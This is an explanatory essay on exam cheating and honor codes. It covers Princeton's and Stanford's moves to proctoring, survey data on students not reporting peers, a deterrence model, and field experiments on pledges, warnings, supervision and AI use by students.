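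Phones were already a problem in exams before AI. The Princeton University Honor Committee's *Aggregate Statistics, 2015-2019* (2020) lists 48 reports of prohibited aids in exams over five academic years, and 20 of them concerned phones, more than any other aid. But a student with a phone in 2015 had to find the answer in her notes or on a website. A chatbot can work from a photo of the question, so a student can now spend less time looking at the screen and get help with problems that no website covers.

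Even a student who notices a classmate's phone may not know whether the classmate is cheating or checking the time. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Commitment to Honor Code Tenets Shaky* (1996) reported a 1996 poll of 2,002 Princeton students in which about 92% said they would not turn someone in on mere suspicion. Reported suspicions also often seem to be dropped before a hearing. In the Honor Committee's records, only two of the 20 reports of copying from a neighbor between 2014 and 2019 reached a hearing. When a student copies, the committee can at least compare the two exam papers for matching answers. A chatbot's answer need not match anyone's, so the witness's word may be the only evidence.

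Peer reporting also requires students to agree that what they saw was against the rules. In a survey of Princeton's class of 2026 by The Daily Princetonian (2026), the student newspaper, 24.8% said they had cheated on an assignment or exam, but more said they had used AI when it was banned (27% of students in arts degrees and 46% of those in engineering). Many students apparently don't think of banned AI use as cheating, so they are unlikely to report a friend for it.

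Naming the cheater is the hardest part of peer reporting. In the 1996 poll, 60% of students said they would not report a close friend they saw cheating, but about 62% said they would report someone they didn't know well. In a large course, though, students often can't name the classmates they don't know well. Jennifer Schwartz Poehlmann, who teaches chemistry at Stanford, told The Stanford Daily (*Stanford to begin exam proctoring following pilot program*, 2026) that upset students had come to her after exams because they had seen someone cheat. They often could not name the cheater or did not want to be a witness, "so there was nothing we could do."

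A University of Virginia survey (2014) found that 98.3% of students had not reported the violation they were asked about. The most common reason, which 15% gave, was that they did not want to report someone they knew, and 4.4% did not know how to report.

The penalty makes it even harder to name someone. At Princeton, a first serious offense typically means a year's suspension, according to Princeton University's *Report from the Honor System Review Committee* (2018). Reporting can also be hard on the accuser. The editor of The Daily Princetonian thought some students had become reluctant to report after reading about a student whose accusation went to a retrial. There, an administrator defending the accused questioned her and, she said, made her feel as if she were the one on trial.

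That happened in the 1990s, when an accuser could at least expect the matter to stay on campus. Jarrett and Gordin write that students now fear being doxxed (having their personal details published online) or shamed by their peers. Many therefore report anonymously, which makes it hard for the committee to investigate because it has no witness to question. Under Oberlin College's *Honor Code Charter* (2026), the student managing a case can ask for its dismissal if the person complaining stays anonymous, the professor doesn't want to pursue it and there is too little other evidence.

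### Stanford allows proctoring

Stanford recorded 136 honor code violations in 2018–19, two of them reported by students, and 393 in 2020–21, none reported by students. *Stanford Has "Significant Increase" in Cheating*, an article in the newsletter The Cheat Sheet, quotes lower counts from an earlier Stanford Daily story, with a peak of 296. By either count, violations more than doubled while courses were online, over a year before ChatGPT was released.

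The zero is weak evidence about peer reporting, because students taking exams at home could not see each other. The two reports out of 136 are better evidence, since most students were then taking exams in the same room, and they did see cheating. In a 2016–17 survey, 50% of students said they had observed others breaking the code, while 10% admitted breaking it themselves.

In April 2023, Stanford's Faculty Senate considered a motion to give instructors the right to "reasonable proctoring of in-person exams" (Stanford University, 2023). Students largely opposed proctoring at the time. The revised *Honor Code* allowed proctoring only within a study lasting two to four years, and ruled out remote proctoring. The 2023 changes also ended students' obligation to report each other.

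Stanford's proctoring pilot began with seven courses in spring 2024 and had grown to 28 a year later, according to the university's *Faculty Senate hears report on proctoring pilot, academic integrity issues* (2025). Proctors used seating charts, and the group running the pilot encouraged them to check IDs and have students put their belongings away. When a professor asked how the group would measure the effect objectively, co-chair Poehlmann said so few students had reported violations that reliable statistics on cheating were hard to get. The group was analyzing surveys from before and after exams instead.

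The results the group presented a year later were mostly opinions. Instructors said that proctoring clarified standards and reduced students' frustration, and one student called it "more of a fair level playing field." At least one instructor had asked to join the study because she was worried about AI, and instructors who choose to proctor probably like it more than those who don't. The study therefore shows that proctoring was workable and fairly popular at Stanford, but not how much cheating it prevented. Experiments elsewhere have tested that better.

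Stanford University's *Faculty Senate votes to allow proctoring, amend Open Access Policy* (2026) reports that the senate voted unanimously on April 23, 2026 to allow proctoring of in-person assessments, after the student government had agreed. Poehlmann told the senate that Stanford's expectations put "an unsustainable moral burden" on students, who had to choose between cheating to keep up and reporting their peers. Since September 1, instructors across the university have been able to choose whether to proctor. Stanford University's *Updates to Stanford’s Policy on Proctoring* (2026) adds that a new bylaw recommends that all sections of a course take the same approach to proctoring.

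### Princeton requires it

Jarrett and Gordin write that significant numbers of Princeton undergraduates and professors had asked for proctored exams over the past few years, and more often in the last six months, because they thought cheating on exams had become widespread. In an Inside Higher Ed article republished on the website of AACRAO, an association of college registrars, Princeton sociology professor Kim Lane Scheppele said that much of the demand came from students who felt they "could not enforce the honor code any longer". The current and former student chairs of the Honor Committee also endorsed the proposal for proctoring.

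Other students were more divided. Jarrett and Gordin report that a majority of undergraduates in a student government survey favored proctoring or were indifferent. *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams* (Bonette, 2026) reports that 50.1% of the 806 students surveyed were in favor and 44.9% were opposed.

The faculty approved the proposal on May 11, 2026, with one dissenting vote, and supervision became mandatory for in-class exams on July 1. Proctors watch but do not interfere. If they suspect cheating, they write down what they saw, report it to the Honor Committee and make themselves available to testify. The committee still hears the cases, and students still sign the pledge and have a duty to report.

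Proctors make accusations under their own names, which students had been unwilling to do, and they don't have to live with the accused afterwards. However, they may not see much more than the students did. Tricia Bertram Gallant, who directs the academic integrity office at the University of California, San Diego, calls proctoring a "medium-security" measure. In a class of 30, a proctor can check IDs and watch for phones and smart glasses, but in a class of 600 that depends on how many proctors there are.

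The change also does not affect most coursework. A separate committee of faculty and students still handles cases involving problem sets, papers and take-home exams. In The Daily Princetonian's survey of 501 graduating seniors in 2025, about 30% admitted cheating at least once and 27.7% had used ChatGPT on an assignment when it was not allowed. WHYY's *Princeton ends century-old tradition of unsupervised exams amid AI concerns* reports that 44.6% knew of a violation and chose not to report it. Only 0.4% had reported anyone.

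Oberlin made a smaller change in 2026. Its earlier charter said that professors did not proctor exams. The new one lets them decide whether to proctor, and it keeps the pledge, student hearings and duty to report. It also lists unauthorized use of AI as a violation.

A code's origin can affect its chances of reform. At Middlebury, a review committee found the duty to report unrealistic and recommended letting professors proctor. According to The Middlebury Campus' *Honor Code Review Committee report recommends changes to constitution*, this would mean amending a constitution that students wrote. Two-thirds of all undergraduates have to vote and two-thirds of those voting have to agree, so at least 44% of the student body must support the change. A collegewide proposal to introduce proctoring failed in December 2025. At Princeton, where the ban on proctoring was a faculty rule, a single faculty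 vote was enough to lift it.

### What had failed before AI

Princeton seniors rarely reported each other for cheating even before they had chatbots. The table combines The Daily Princetonian's *Curve Breakers, Record Takers, and Money Makers*, on the class of 2022, with the newspaper's surveys of 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026. The figures are percentages of the seniors who responded. The first cheating figure is an average of the rates for arts and engineering students, weighted by their numbers.

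| Class | Admitted cheating | Knew of a violation and did not report it | Had reported a peer | Used AI when not allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 21 | – | 0.6 | – |
| 2023 | 25.4 | 33.6 | 0.9 | – |
| 2024 | 28.8 | 42 | 0 | 15.2 |
| 2025 | 30 | 44.6 | 0.4 | 27.7 |
| 2026 | 24.8 | 46.8 | under 1 | 27 (arts), 46 (engineering) |

The class of 2022 graduated before the release of ChatGPT, and only 0.6% of its members had reported a peer. Reporting was already so rare that AI can't have caused it to collapse later. The share of seniors who knew of a violation and didn't report it rose by 13 points between 2023 and 2026. Since hardly anyone reported in any of these years, the most likely reason is that more students knew about cheating, perhaps because classmates were more open about using AI.

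Between the classes of 2024 and 2025, forbidden use of ChatGPT rose by more than 12 percentage points, while admitted cheating rose by about one. As in the high school surveys, some students may have swapped an older way of cheating for a newer one, while others didn't count AI as cheating. These are voluntary newspaper surveys, so small changes from year to year mean little.

Older evidence also suggests problems with unsupervised exams. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Honor System* reports a 1978 survey in which 17% of 529 randomly selected students admitted cheating on an in-class exam. The magazine's *Students Back Honor System* (1994) describes a telephone poll that year in which students overwhelmingly supported the code but believed most violations went unreported. Middlebury's economics department began proctoring in 2014. Brian Conrad, a Stanford mathematician who helped draft the university's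 reforms, said the idea that students would report each other "had been broken here for a long time."

AI did make that failure more serious. Students can get more help from a chatbot in a few unwatched seconds than they could from a crib sheet. Princeton professors have also replaced many take-home exams with in-class ones since late 2022, because they could no longer trust the take-home results. As a result, more of a student's grade depended on exams where no one was reporting cheating. Conrad said that ChatGPT also helped win over Stanford's student government by making existing problems easier to see.

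The Honor Committee's case numbers are small, but they fit this account. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *What's Foul and Fair When Students Use AI?* reports that the committee found seven students responsible for using unauthorized material in exams between 2015 and 2020, and 14 between 2020 and 2025. *Princeton Ends 133-Year-Old Tradition as Data Shows AI Cheating Cases Increase*, which reproduces figures from the committee, gives 33 reports in each period, with hearings rising from 13 to 24. If those figures are right, a larger share of the reports were strong enough to pursue in the second period.

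AI-related cases had risen again in the newer five-year report that the committee published in September 2026, according to The Daily Princetonian's *AI-related Honor Code cases climb in latest five-year report* (2026). The report came out only weeks into the first term with proctors, so it provides a baseline but doesn't show their effect. Even next year's numbers will be hard to interpret, because proctors should both deter cheating and catch more of it.

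### Does supervision destroy trust?

The main objection to proctoring is that it treats honest students as suspects. Randy Evans, a 1969 Princeton graduate, wrote to the alumni magazine that it implies the university expects students to cheat and then lie when they sign the pledge. Another alumnus, James Wright, remembered feeling a "tiny surge of pride" every time he signed. *Can honor survive the 21st century?*, a 2026 guest essay in The Daily Princetonian, argues that exam arrangements matter less than "what kind of community you are willing to live in."

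There are reasons beyond nostalgia to keep exams unsupervised. People who know that others trust them may behave better to deserve that trust, and students who have never taken an unsupervised exam have had less practice at being honest when nobody is looking. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *A Question of Honor* reports that an earlier Princeton panel compared the university with other colleges and concluded that its honor code deterred cheating better than any system of proctoring. That conclusion has the same weakness as other comparisons between colleges with and without codes.

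But the old system relied on surveillance as well as trust, because students had to watch one another. Peter Turchi, an alumnus who was horrified by Princeton's decision, conceded that students had in effect been proctoring the exams themselves, as long as they reported violations. When they stop watching, honest students have to trust classmates they know are cheating, and may lose marks in a course graded on a curve.

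Nadia Makuc, who led Princeton's Honor Committee in 2025–26, believes that most students support proctoring because it relieves them of turning in their peers, according to Entrepreneur's *Princeton University Had This Rule for 133 Years*. Bertram Gallant calls proctors a "gift" to students, who can focus on the exam while someone else makes sure it is fair. Randolph College in Virginia lets students choose whether to take a test in a proctored room, and Holly Tatum, a psychologist there, says many like to because nobody can then accuse them of cheating.

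The pledge had also lost much of its appeal. In The Daily Princetonian's surveys, 23.4% of the class of 2022 viewed it favorably, compared with 15.8% of the class of 2023. Alumni who remember the code binding the community together may be right about Princeton in the 1950s, but few recent graduates would recognize that description.

Stanford students raised a more practical objection in 2023, that biased proctors might watch Black and brown students more closely. Stanford now trains its proctors with scenarios meant to reduce bias. Relying on students to report each other doesn't remove this risk. In Virginia's 2014 survey, men, athletes, and African-American and multiracial students were slightly more likely than others to feel that people would suspect them of a violation. A proctor who has to sign a report and answer questions about it is at least easier to hold accountable than an anonymous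 classmate.

Supervised exams could still weaken honesty elsewhere, if students conclude that preventing cheating is now the staff's job and that anything nobody checks is allowed. Cheating would increase most on essays and problem sets, because staff can't watch students write them. Stanford could test this more easily than Princeton, since some of its instructors will proctor and others won't. It could ask students in both kinds of course how they did their take-home work. The comparison would be fairer if Stanford assigned courses to proctoring at random, because instructors who already suspect cheating are probably the most likely to choose proctoring.

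## Pledges, warnings and supervision in field experiments

In experiments, economists and psychologists have randomly assigned students to sign a pledge, read a warning or take a closely supervised exam. They then look for cheating in the answers or web traffic instead of asking students about it. Random assignment keeps honest students from choosing their own group, as they may when they choose colleges with honor codes.

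### The deterrence model

Deterrence means preventing an act through the expected chance and cost of getting caught. The economist Gary Becker applied the idea to crime in 1968. In the version used for exams, a student cheats when

B > p × F + m

where B is the benefit of cheating (a better grade or a free evening), p is the chance of getting caught, F is the penalty and m is the moral cost, meaning the guilt or loss of self-respect.

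Suppose a student rates the benefit of cheating at 10, the penalty at 100 and her moral reluctance at 5, all on the same scale, and puts her chance of getting caught at 2%. The expected penalty is 0.02 × 100 = 2. Adding her reluctance gives 7, which is less than the benefit, so she cheats. If the university doubles the penalty, the total rises to 9 and she still cheats. If it instead adds supervisors and raises the chance of getting caught to 10%, the total rises to 15 and she doesn't. With the original penalty and supervision, a pledge would have to raise her reluctance by more than 3 to stop her.

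If deterrence is calculated as the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, doubling either has the same effect. But a university that already expels cheaters can't punish them much more harshly, while it can raise a 2% chance of getting caught to 20%. If the chance is zero, the size of the penalty makes no difference, and only a student's moral reluctance to cheat is left. A student using a chatbot alone is close to that position when the instructor can't detect it.

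Universities use pledges to raise the moral cost of cheating (m). Supervision raises the probability of being caught (p) and lowers the benefit of cheating (B), since a student who has to hide her phone gets less out of it. A warning changes neither p nor the penalty (F), but it may change what students believe about them, and students act on those beliefs. A sanction imposes F and also shows the student that someone is checking, so she will expect a higher p next time.

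The moral cost is the hardest of the four to define precisely. Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely argued in 2008 that people try to balance what they gain from cheating against their wish to keep thinking of themselves as honest. As an example, Corrigan-Gibbs, Gupta and colleagues write in *Deterring Cheating in Online Environments* (2015) that stealing a dollar from a friend's wallet hurts the thief's self-image more than stealing a pen from the friend's house. Similarly, a student may feel worse about submitting a chatbot's essay than about having the chatbot rewrite her own, even if the rules forbid both.

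Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues cite a review of 63 studies of honesty, which concluded that some people cheat whatever the conditions and others never do. Only the people in between respond to monitoring or guilt, so even an effective measure against cheating will leave some of it.

### Close supervision in a German lecture hall

Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Cheating in Exams*, tested supervision and a pledge in two real exams at a German business school. Both exams were compulsory for first-semester students and had 30 multiple-choice questions, in the same order for every student. Supervision was normally light, with two to four staff watching up to 200 students. Reporting a student disturbed the exam and meant paperwork for the supervisor afterwards.

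The trial's registration, *Does Commitment to a No-Cheating Rule Affect Academic Cheating?* (Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke, 2019), reports that the researchers randomly assigned 766 students to lecture halls and seats, with an empty seat between neighbors. In the control halls, each supervisor watched 44.2 students on average from the front of the room. In the closely supervised halls, each watched 8.4 on average, from points spread throughout the hall. In a third set of halls, supervision was normal, but students signed a declaration on the cover sheet that they would not use unauthorized materials or give or receive unauthorized help. The second exam, taken by 353 of the same students, compared only the declaration with the control.

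The researchers measured copying by comparing neighbors' answers with those of students who sat apart. They assigned seats at random so that friends choosing to sit together couldn't inflate the result. Under normal supervision, at least 7.7% of neighboring pairs copied. Close supervision eliminated copying, while the declaration doubled it to an implied rate of roughly 15% of pairs.

Lin and Levitt (2020) found much the same about supervision in a general science course at a top university. At least 10% of the students had cheated, and cheating virtually disappeared when seats were assigned at random and monitoring increased. Because both changed at once, their study can't separate the effect of monitoring from that of random seating. The German experiment can, since every group had random seats.

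The German result comes from heavy supervision, though. At 8.4 students per supervisor, an exam for 200 people needs 24 supervisors instead of the usual four or five. The experiment did not include an intermediate level, such as ten supervisors, which is closer to what a university could afford every term.

### Why a declaration might make things worse

In every hall, supervisors read out the rules and announced that anyone they caught cheating would fail. Students therefore learned nothing new about the rules from the declaration, which the researchers had worded neutrally, without any appeal to ethics. The researchers concluded from further experiments that the declaration had weakened the social norm of academic integrity. A student who has to sign a promise not to cheat may infer that the university has a problem with cheating and that her classmates are less honest than she thought.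 If cheating seems more normal to her, she feels less guilty about doing it. In the model's terms, the declaration lowered m, although the university would have expected it to raise m.

To check this, the researchers asked students after the exam what share of the other students would cheat if they could not get caught. In 2019 they also attributed part of the effect to psychological reactance, the urge to do something because it is forbidden. The published abstract from 2024 mentions only the weakened norm. In a separate set of experiments, the team found that people who score high on reactance did not respond differently to such declarations.

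Other universities might not see the same result. This one had no honor code, and the department had never asked for such a signature, so the request probably stood out. At Princeton, where students have signed a pledge on every exam for more than a century, students would learn almost nothing from the request. The treatment also applied to whole halls, so a hall with an unusually lax supervisor could account for some of the difference, and the researchers registered the trial only after it had ended. The experiment is strong evidence that a signature does not reliably reduce copying, but weaker evidence that signatures usually increase it.

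The contrary result comes from an American finance course. Fendler, Yates and Godbey, in *Proof that a simple positive approach can reduce student cheating*, compared two sections that took the same 40-question final exam with the same professor. One section's answer sheet included the university's honor code for students to sign. Neighbors had versions of the exam that looked identical but differed in small details. In one question, for example, a tutor worked 18 hours on one version and 16 on the other. The right answer on one version was wrong on the other, so a student who copied would tend to share wrong answers with a neighbor.

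By chance alone, a fifth of wrong answers should have matched a neighbor's. In the room without the honor code 31.1% matched, and in the room with it 28.8% did. At a threshold of 95% certainty, 23.76% of the students who had not signed the code were probable copiers, compared with 17.65% of those who had. With about a hundred students in each room, that is a difference of six students, which could easily be chance. The difference is larger at the strictest threshold, with 22 probable copiers among the students who had not signed and 10 among those who had.

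Students were not randomly assigned to the two sections, and they chose their own seats. Any other difference between the rooms, such as how many friends sat together, would be counted as an effect of the signature. Fendler and colleagues also suggest that the sudden appearance of an honor code on a final exam may have frightened students. If so, it worked as a warning by making students think they were more likely to be caught, and the effect would fade as they got used to it.

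The same article summarizes a more striking experiment by Bing and colleagues (2012), who looked for evidence of cheating in business students' homework. They found it in nearly half of the control group's assignments, about a quarter of those from students who had received either an honor code reminder or a warning, and about 12% of those from students who had received both. Homework is closer than an exam to the work that students now do with AI, so this is the most encouraging result for universities that can't supervise that work. The bigger experiments haven't found effects this large.

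Other tests of reminders in real exams have mostly been disappointing. Klijn, Mdaghri Alaoui and Vorsatz studied an online exam that replaced a classroom one during the pandemic. Students got the same questions at different times, and those who got a question later answered it correctly 7.7% more often and took 18.1% less time, presumably because students were sharing answers. Halfway through, the university reminded some students of its code of ethics, which had no effect on cheating. *Do Academic Honesty Statements Work?* reports a randomized experiment that found no significant difference in exam scores between students who had to acknowledge an honesty statement and those who didn't. But scores are a poor measure of cheating, because cheaters don't always do well.

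*Effects of Trust and Threat Messaging on Academic Cheating* compared four university classes with a total of 296 students. One class took a proctored exam and the other three took unproctored exams. Students cheated more without a proctor, even when the instructor had expressed trust in them or threatened them with punishment. Each condition had only one class, so the proctored class may simply have been more honest.

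The best-designed evidence on the other side comes from China and Canada. OISE, the University of Toronto's education institute, describes two double-blind field studies in which researchers randomly assigned more than 1,500 students to receive different written reminders, or none, at the start of a real exam. The institute calls the reminders a "simple, yet effective, strategy". The start of an exam is a better moment for an appeal to honesty than a box to tick before uploading an essay, because students are sitting among classmates and know that the next two hours count.

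### Honor codes and warnings online

Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues tested their honor code and stern warning in a 409-student exam in August 2014 and repeated the experiment in February 2015, with 632 students across the two rounds. The exams were for a free algorithms course that Microsoft Research India ran for engineering students, with an internship interview for the top scorers. At about the time of the first exam, the researchers also ran a similar experiment with online workers in India and the United States.

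Students in the honor code group typed out a promise not to visit other websites during the exam. Those in the warning group typed out a sentence about the possible penalties for cheating, such as having their course accounts suspended. To catch cheaters, the researchers checked the one written answer for plagiarism. They also set up a decoy website that came up first in a Google search for any of the questions and offered a button to show the answer. When a student clicked it, the page appeared to time out and recorded the visit. The site could not identify students who searched on a phone, so the true cheating rates were probably higher.

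In the second experiment, the researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to guess facts about a website from its name alone. They told the workers not to visit the site and offered a dollar for getting every answer right. The site listed all the answers, and the researchers could tell from its server logs who had visited. They analyzed 2,124 of the 2,378 completed surveys.

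The table shows the percentage who cheated. The honor code figures in the last three rows are calculated from the researchers' counts of participants and cheaters.

| Setting | No message | Honor code | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online exam, August 2014 | 34 | 25 | 15 |
| Online exam, February 2015 | 26 | 26 | 13 |
| Online workers, India | 42 | 36 | 18 |
| Online workers, United States | 19 | 15 | 10 |

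The warning cut cheating roughly in half in all four settings, although the result for the smaller February exam fell just short of statistical significance. The honor code never made a significant difference, but it may have had a small effect, because people who typed it out cheated a little less in three of the four settings. The August exam had only about 130 students in each group, so the data fit anything from a slight increase in cheating to a fall of 20 percentage points.

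Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues think people take a promise less seriously on a screen than on paper, and they compare on-screen promises to software terms of service, which hardly anyone reads. They cite a study by LoSchiavo and Shatz in which agreeing to an honor code had no effect on cheating in an online task. Students now submit most of their work through a website, so a pledge about AI would usually be the weaker, on-screen kind.

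The honor code did reduce the share of cheaters who admitted cheating. At the end of the survey, the researchers asked workers whether they had visited the site. In India, 38.0% of the cheaters who had seen no message admitted it, compared with 10.5% of those who had typed out the honor code. From these answers alone, the code would appear to have cut cheating from about 16% of workers to 4%, but in the server logs it fell from 42% to 36%.

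This strengthens the suspicion that students at colleges with honor codes report less cheating partly because they are less willing to admit it. The workers were answering the people who paid them, which must have made them warier than students filling in an anonymous questionnaire. But if a one-sentence promise can reduce admissions by more than two-thirds, a code that threatens expulsion could plausibly discourage enough of them to account for a good part of the gap between colleges.

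Two features of the exam experiment would be different today. Cheating did not help students then. Cheaters answered 30% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 40% for honest students, and none of the plagiarized answers was correct. Two students handed in a passage from an ornithology journal about cowbirds, which was the top search result for "risky edges", a phrase in the question. A chatbot would have given them a usable answer. Cheating is therefore much more useful now, and a warning that deterred half the cheaters in 2014 would probably deter fewer. The warning was also new to the students. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues expect people to become numb to a warning they see before every test, and to ignore it if cheating is hard to detect.

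### Announcing detection and catching someone

A warning works by changing beliefs, so it should fail when students don't find it credible. In *Information and Credible Sanctions in Curbing Online Cheating Among Undergraduates*, Dench and Joyce (2022) told randomly chosen students that the instructors could detect plagiarism, which had little effect. They also tested telling students who had cheated that they had been caught and were now on a watch list. These students made at least 65% fewer attempts to cheat afterwards, though the exact figure varied by class and sample.

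The two experiments' results on warnings seem to conflict, but the messages were different. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues stated the consequences of cheating and made students type them out. Dench and Joyce's announcement described what the instructors were able to do, which students have heard many times without seeing any consequences. A student who gets a notice with her own name on it knows that the software works.

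Some of the fall may also be due to students finding a method that the software didn't catch, since Dench and Joyce could count only the cheating they could detect. This matters more with AI than it did with copied solutions, because a student caught submitting a chatbot's text can learn to rewrite it, and her record will then look the same as that of a student who has stopped.

### Moral reminders

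Much of the optimism about pledges goes back to laboratory studies that have not held up. In the best known, Mazar, Amir and Ariely asked some participants to recall the Ten Commandments before a task in which they could cheat for money, and these participants cheated less. The idea was that thinking about morality makes cheating feel more wrong, even to people who can't list the commandments or don't believe in them. Verschuere and colleagues repeated the experiment on a large scale in 2018 and could not confirm the effect.

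In the other study, Shu and colleagues (2012) reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than at the bottom afterwards. Offices could apply this at no cost by moving the declaration. But Kristal and colleagues failed to replicate the result in 2020, and the next year Simonsohn and colleagues published evidence that cast doubt on the data, which led to the retraction of the 2012 paper. The British government's Behavioural Insights Team had already tried moving a declaration to the top of an application for a tax discount, and its results suggested that fraud might have gone up.

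Cagala, Glogowsky and colleagues (2024), in *Commitment requests do not affect truth-telling in laboratory and online experiments*, cite these failures as a reason for their own tests with almost 700 people. Some participants first signed a statement acknowledging "the principles of ethically sound behavior". Others signed a promise to follow the rules, and this promise mentioned exclusion from future experiments. Participants then drew a number from one to six on a computer, which recorded the draw, and received five euros if they reported a five. About 32% lied, whatever they had signed and whether they were in a laboratory or at home.

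The same researchers had earlier reported a different result in *Content Matters* (Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke, 2019), where a morally charged declaration made people more honest, a neutral one had no effect, and a neutral one with a threat made them less honest. After referees raised concerns about the design and statistical power, the team reworked the experiment and preregistered it, and the differences disappeared. They deserve credit for publishing the second result, which is a reason for caution about all the small studies of pledges that nobody has repeated.

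Students' expectations of each other also help explain why a declaration did harm in the German exams but not in the laboratory. Cagala and colleagues point out that students taking an exam start with a high opinion of each other's honesty, which a declaration can lower, while participants in a laboratory game expect less of strangers. Surveys of teenagers suggest that students already have a fairly low opinion of each other's honesty in using AI, so a pledge about chatbots may do less harm.

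In a much larger study, Zickfeld and colleagues have since tested 21 differently worded oaths on more than 21,000 online participants in Britain and the United States. Participants played a game in which they could underreport their income to pay less tax. Ten of the oaths raised compliance significantly, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the most effective one nearly halved evasion. Cagala and colleagues' experiments could easily have missed effects of that size, because with fewer than 250 people in a group, the margin of error on a difference between groups is about nine points.

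Some oaths probably do work a little. Le Maux and Necker (2023) found in *Honesty Nudges* that the effect of such messages depends on what they say, not on when people see them. A university can't easily pick the right words, since the experts Zickfeld and colleagues consulted failed to predict which oaths would do best. A pledge on every weekly assignment for four years would also lose the novelty that an oath has in a single tax game.

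### Messages that don't mention cheating

Honesty messages may offend honest students or suggest that everyone else is cheating. To try to avoid both problems, Mukherjee, Rohles and colleagues (2026), in *Can Theory-Informed Message Framing Drive Honest and Motivated Performance*, wrote 45 short messages meant to motivate people. They based the messages on 15 psychological concepts, such as autonomy, self-image and social norms, and had help from a language model and a panel of five experts. One message begins, "It's up to you how you tackle these challenges."

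The participants were 1,232 people in Britain, recruited through an online research platform and paid to make words from scrambled letters in two minutes, with more money for more and longer words. Each participant saw one of the messages for ten seconds, or none. They worked on their own computers and could look up answers on an anagram website. Software flagged anyone who left the page or stopped moving the mouse and then entered a burst of words suspiciously fast.

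Among participants who received no message, 33% cheated on every word, compared with 19% of those who received one. The share who did not cheat at all rose from 53% to 63%, but that difference could be due to chance. The messages did not hurt people's scores or their enjoyment of the task.

The researchers expected messages based on different theories to work differently, but all 15 concepts had about the same effect. Messages meant to increase a feeling of autonomy, for example, did not increase it more than the others did. One explanation is that any supportive message helps. Another is that the ten-second pause caused the effect, whatever the wording. The study can't separate these explanations because the control group saw no message and went straight to the task. A third group that saw neutral text for ten seconds would have distinguished between them.

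The control group was also small, with 73 people against 1,159 who saw a message, so its 33% figure represents 24 people. The true reduction in full cheating could be anywhere from about 3 to 25 percentage points. No one knows how often the software was wrong, and only 4.2% of the 473 people it flagged admitted cheating. The study is a good reason to try friendlier wording in real courses, where a message costs nothing, but its participants could earn at most 25 pence a round by cheating.

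### Where the chance of detection comes from

Few experiments have tested these measures on AI use. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) reports one in which 720 online workers had to summarize a text. The researchers asked some of them not to use AI, made it harder for others by disabling copy and paste or showing the text as an image, and combined the two for the rest. Requests and obstacles cut estimated AI use by about half. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes a smaller test, in which 50 survey participants had to agree to answer without AI. Suspected use fell from 8% to zero, but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. A polite request may be enough for many workers who complete a survey for a small fee, since a chatbot saves them only a few minutes, but a student with an essay due the next morning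 has far more to gain from using one.

Supervision has a clearer effect on AI use. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares the time students spent on math word problems, which a chatbot can handle, and on graph problems, which it handles less well. After the release of ChatGPT, students in unproctored assessments became 11.6% faster at the word problems relative to the graph problems, while students in proctored assessments showed no such change. The students were not randomly assigned, and some may have had permission to use AI, but it is hard to think of a reason other than AI use why they would speed up only on word problems and only in unproctored assessments.

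Researchers who need students to follow a ban on AI seem not to rely on stating the rule alone. In the experiment reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), some students had to study without chatbots. The researchers told them the rule, then put two proctors in each computer lab with seating charts for noting anyone who broke it.

A university can use every part of the deterrence model in an exam room, where proctors can see phones and open browser windows, so warnings are believable and there is evidence to support sanctions. With a take-home essay, the instructor sees only the finished text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Hua and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial detectors flag lightly edited honest work more often than AI text that a student has run through a disguising tool. The threat of detection may even lead students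 to disguise their work. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) tested how a warning about AI detection changes the way people write with a chatbot, but its sample of 21 participants was too small to settle the question.

Pledges and friendly messages are the only measures here that don't depend on detection, and their effects are small and uncertain. A warning can be somewhat credible for a while, as it was on a one-off exam in India, until enough students have used a chatbot without consequences. Dench and Joyce's notices had a larger effect, but an instructor can send one only if she knows who cheated.

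Mistaken accusations weaken deterrence further, because an honest student then faces a penalty too. If q is the chance that an instructor accuses a student who has done nothing wrong, a student gains from cheating when

B > (p − q) × F + m

An instructor who catches 30% of cheaters but also accuses 10% of honest students deters cheating no more than one who catches 20% and never accuses anyone wrongly. If an instructor accuses cheaters and honest students equally often, the penalty does not deter cheating, however severe it is.

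## How students' beliefs about each other affect cheating

Students learn much of what they know about the gains, risks and shame of cheating from other students, although the deterrence model describes a student who decides alone. McCabe and Treviño concluded that beliefs about peers' behavior had more influence on cheating than anything else they measured. If those beliefs do change behavior, a university that stops ten students from cheating will also stop some of their classmates. But cheaters may just be more likely to assume that others cheat, in which case stopping those ten would not change what their classmates do.

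### How one student's cheating affects another

*Academic dishonesty and its relations to peer cheating and culture* (Zhao, Mao et al., 2022) discusses several theories of why a student might cheat more when her classmates do. According to social learning theory, people copy behavior that they have seen benefit others. If a student's roommate submits a chatbot's essay and gets an A, the student learns how to do it, that it can earn a high grade, and that the instructor didn't notice. In the deterrence model, her estimate of the benefit (B) rises and her estimate of the chance of getting caught (p) falls, even though the instructor is no worse at catching cheaters than before.

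A student who thinks everyone cheats also has an excuse, which lets her break a rule she accepts without thinking badly of herself. Researchers call this neutralization, and it lowers the moral cost (m). A rumor or a headline can convince her that everyone cheats, even if she never sees anyone do it.

An honest student may also cheat to avoid falling behind. Suppose the top 20 students in a class get an A, and she ranks 18th. If five students below her use a forbidden chatbot and overtake her, she drops to 23rd and gets a B for the same work, and cheating would only restore her original rank.

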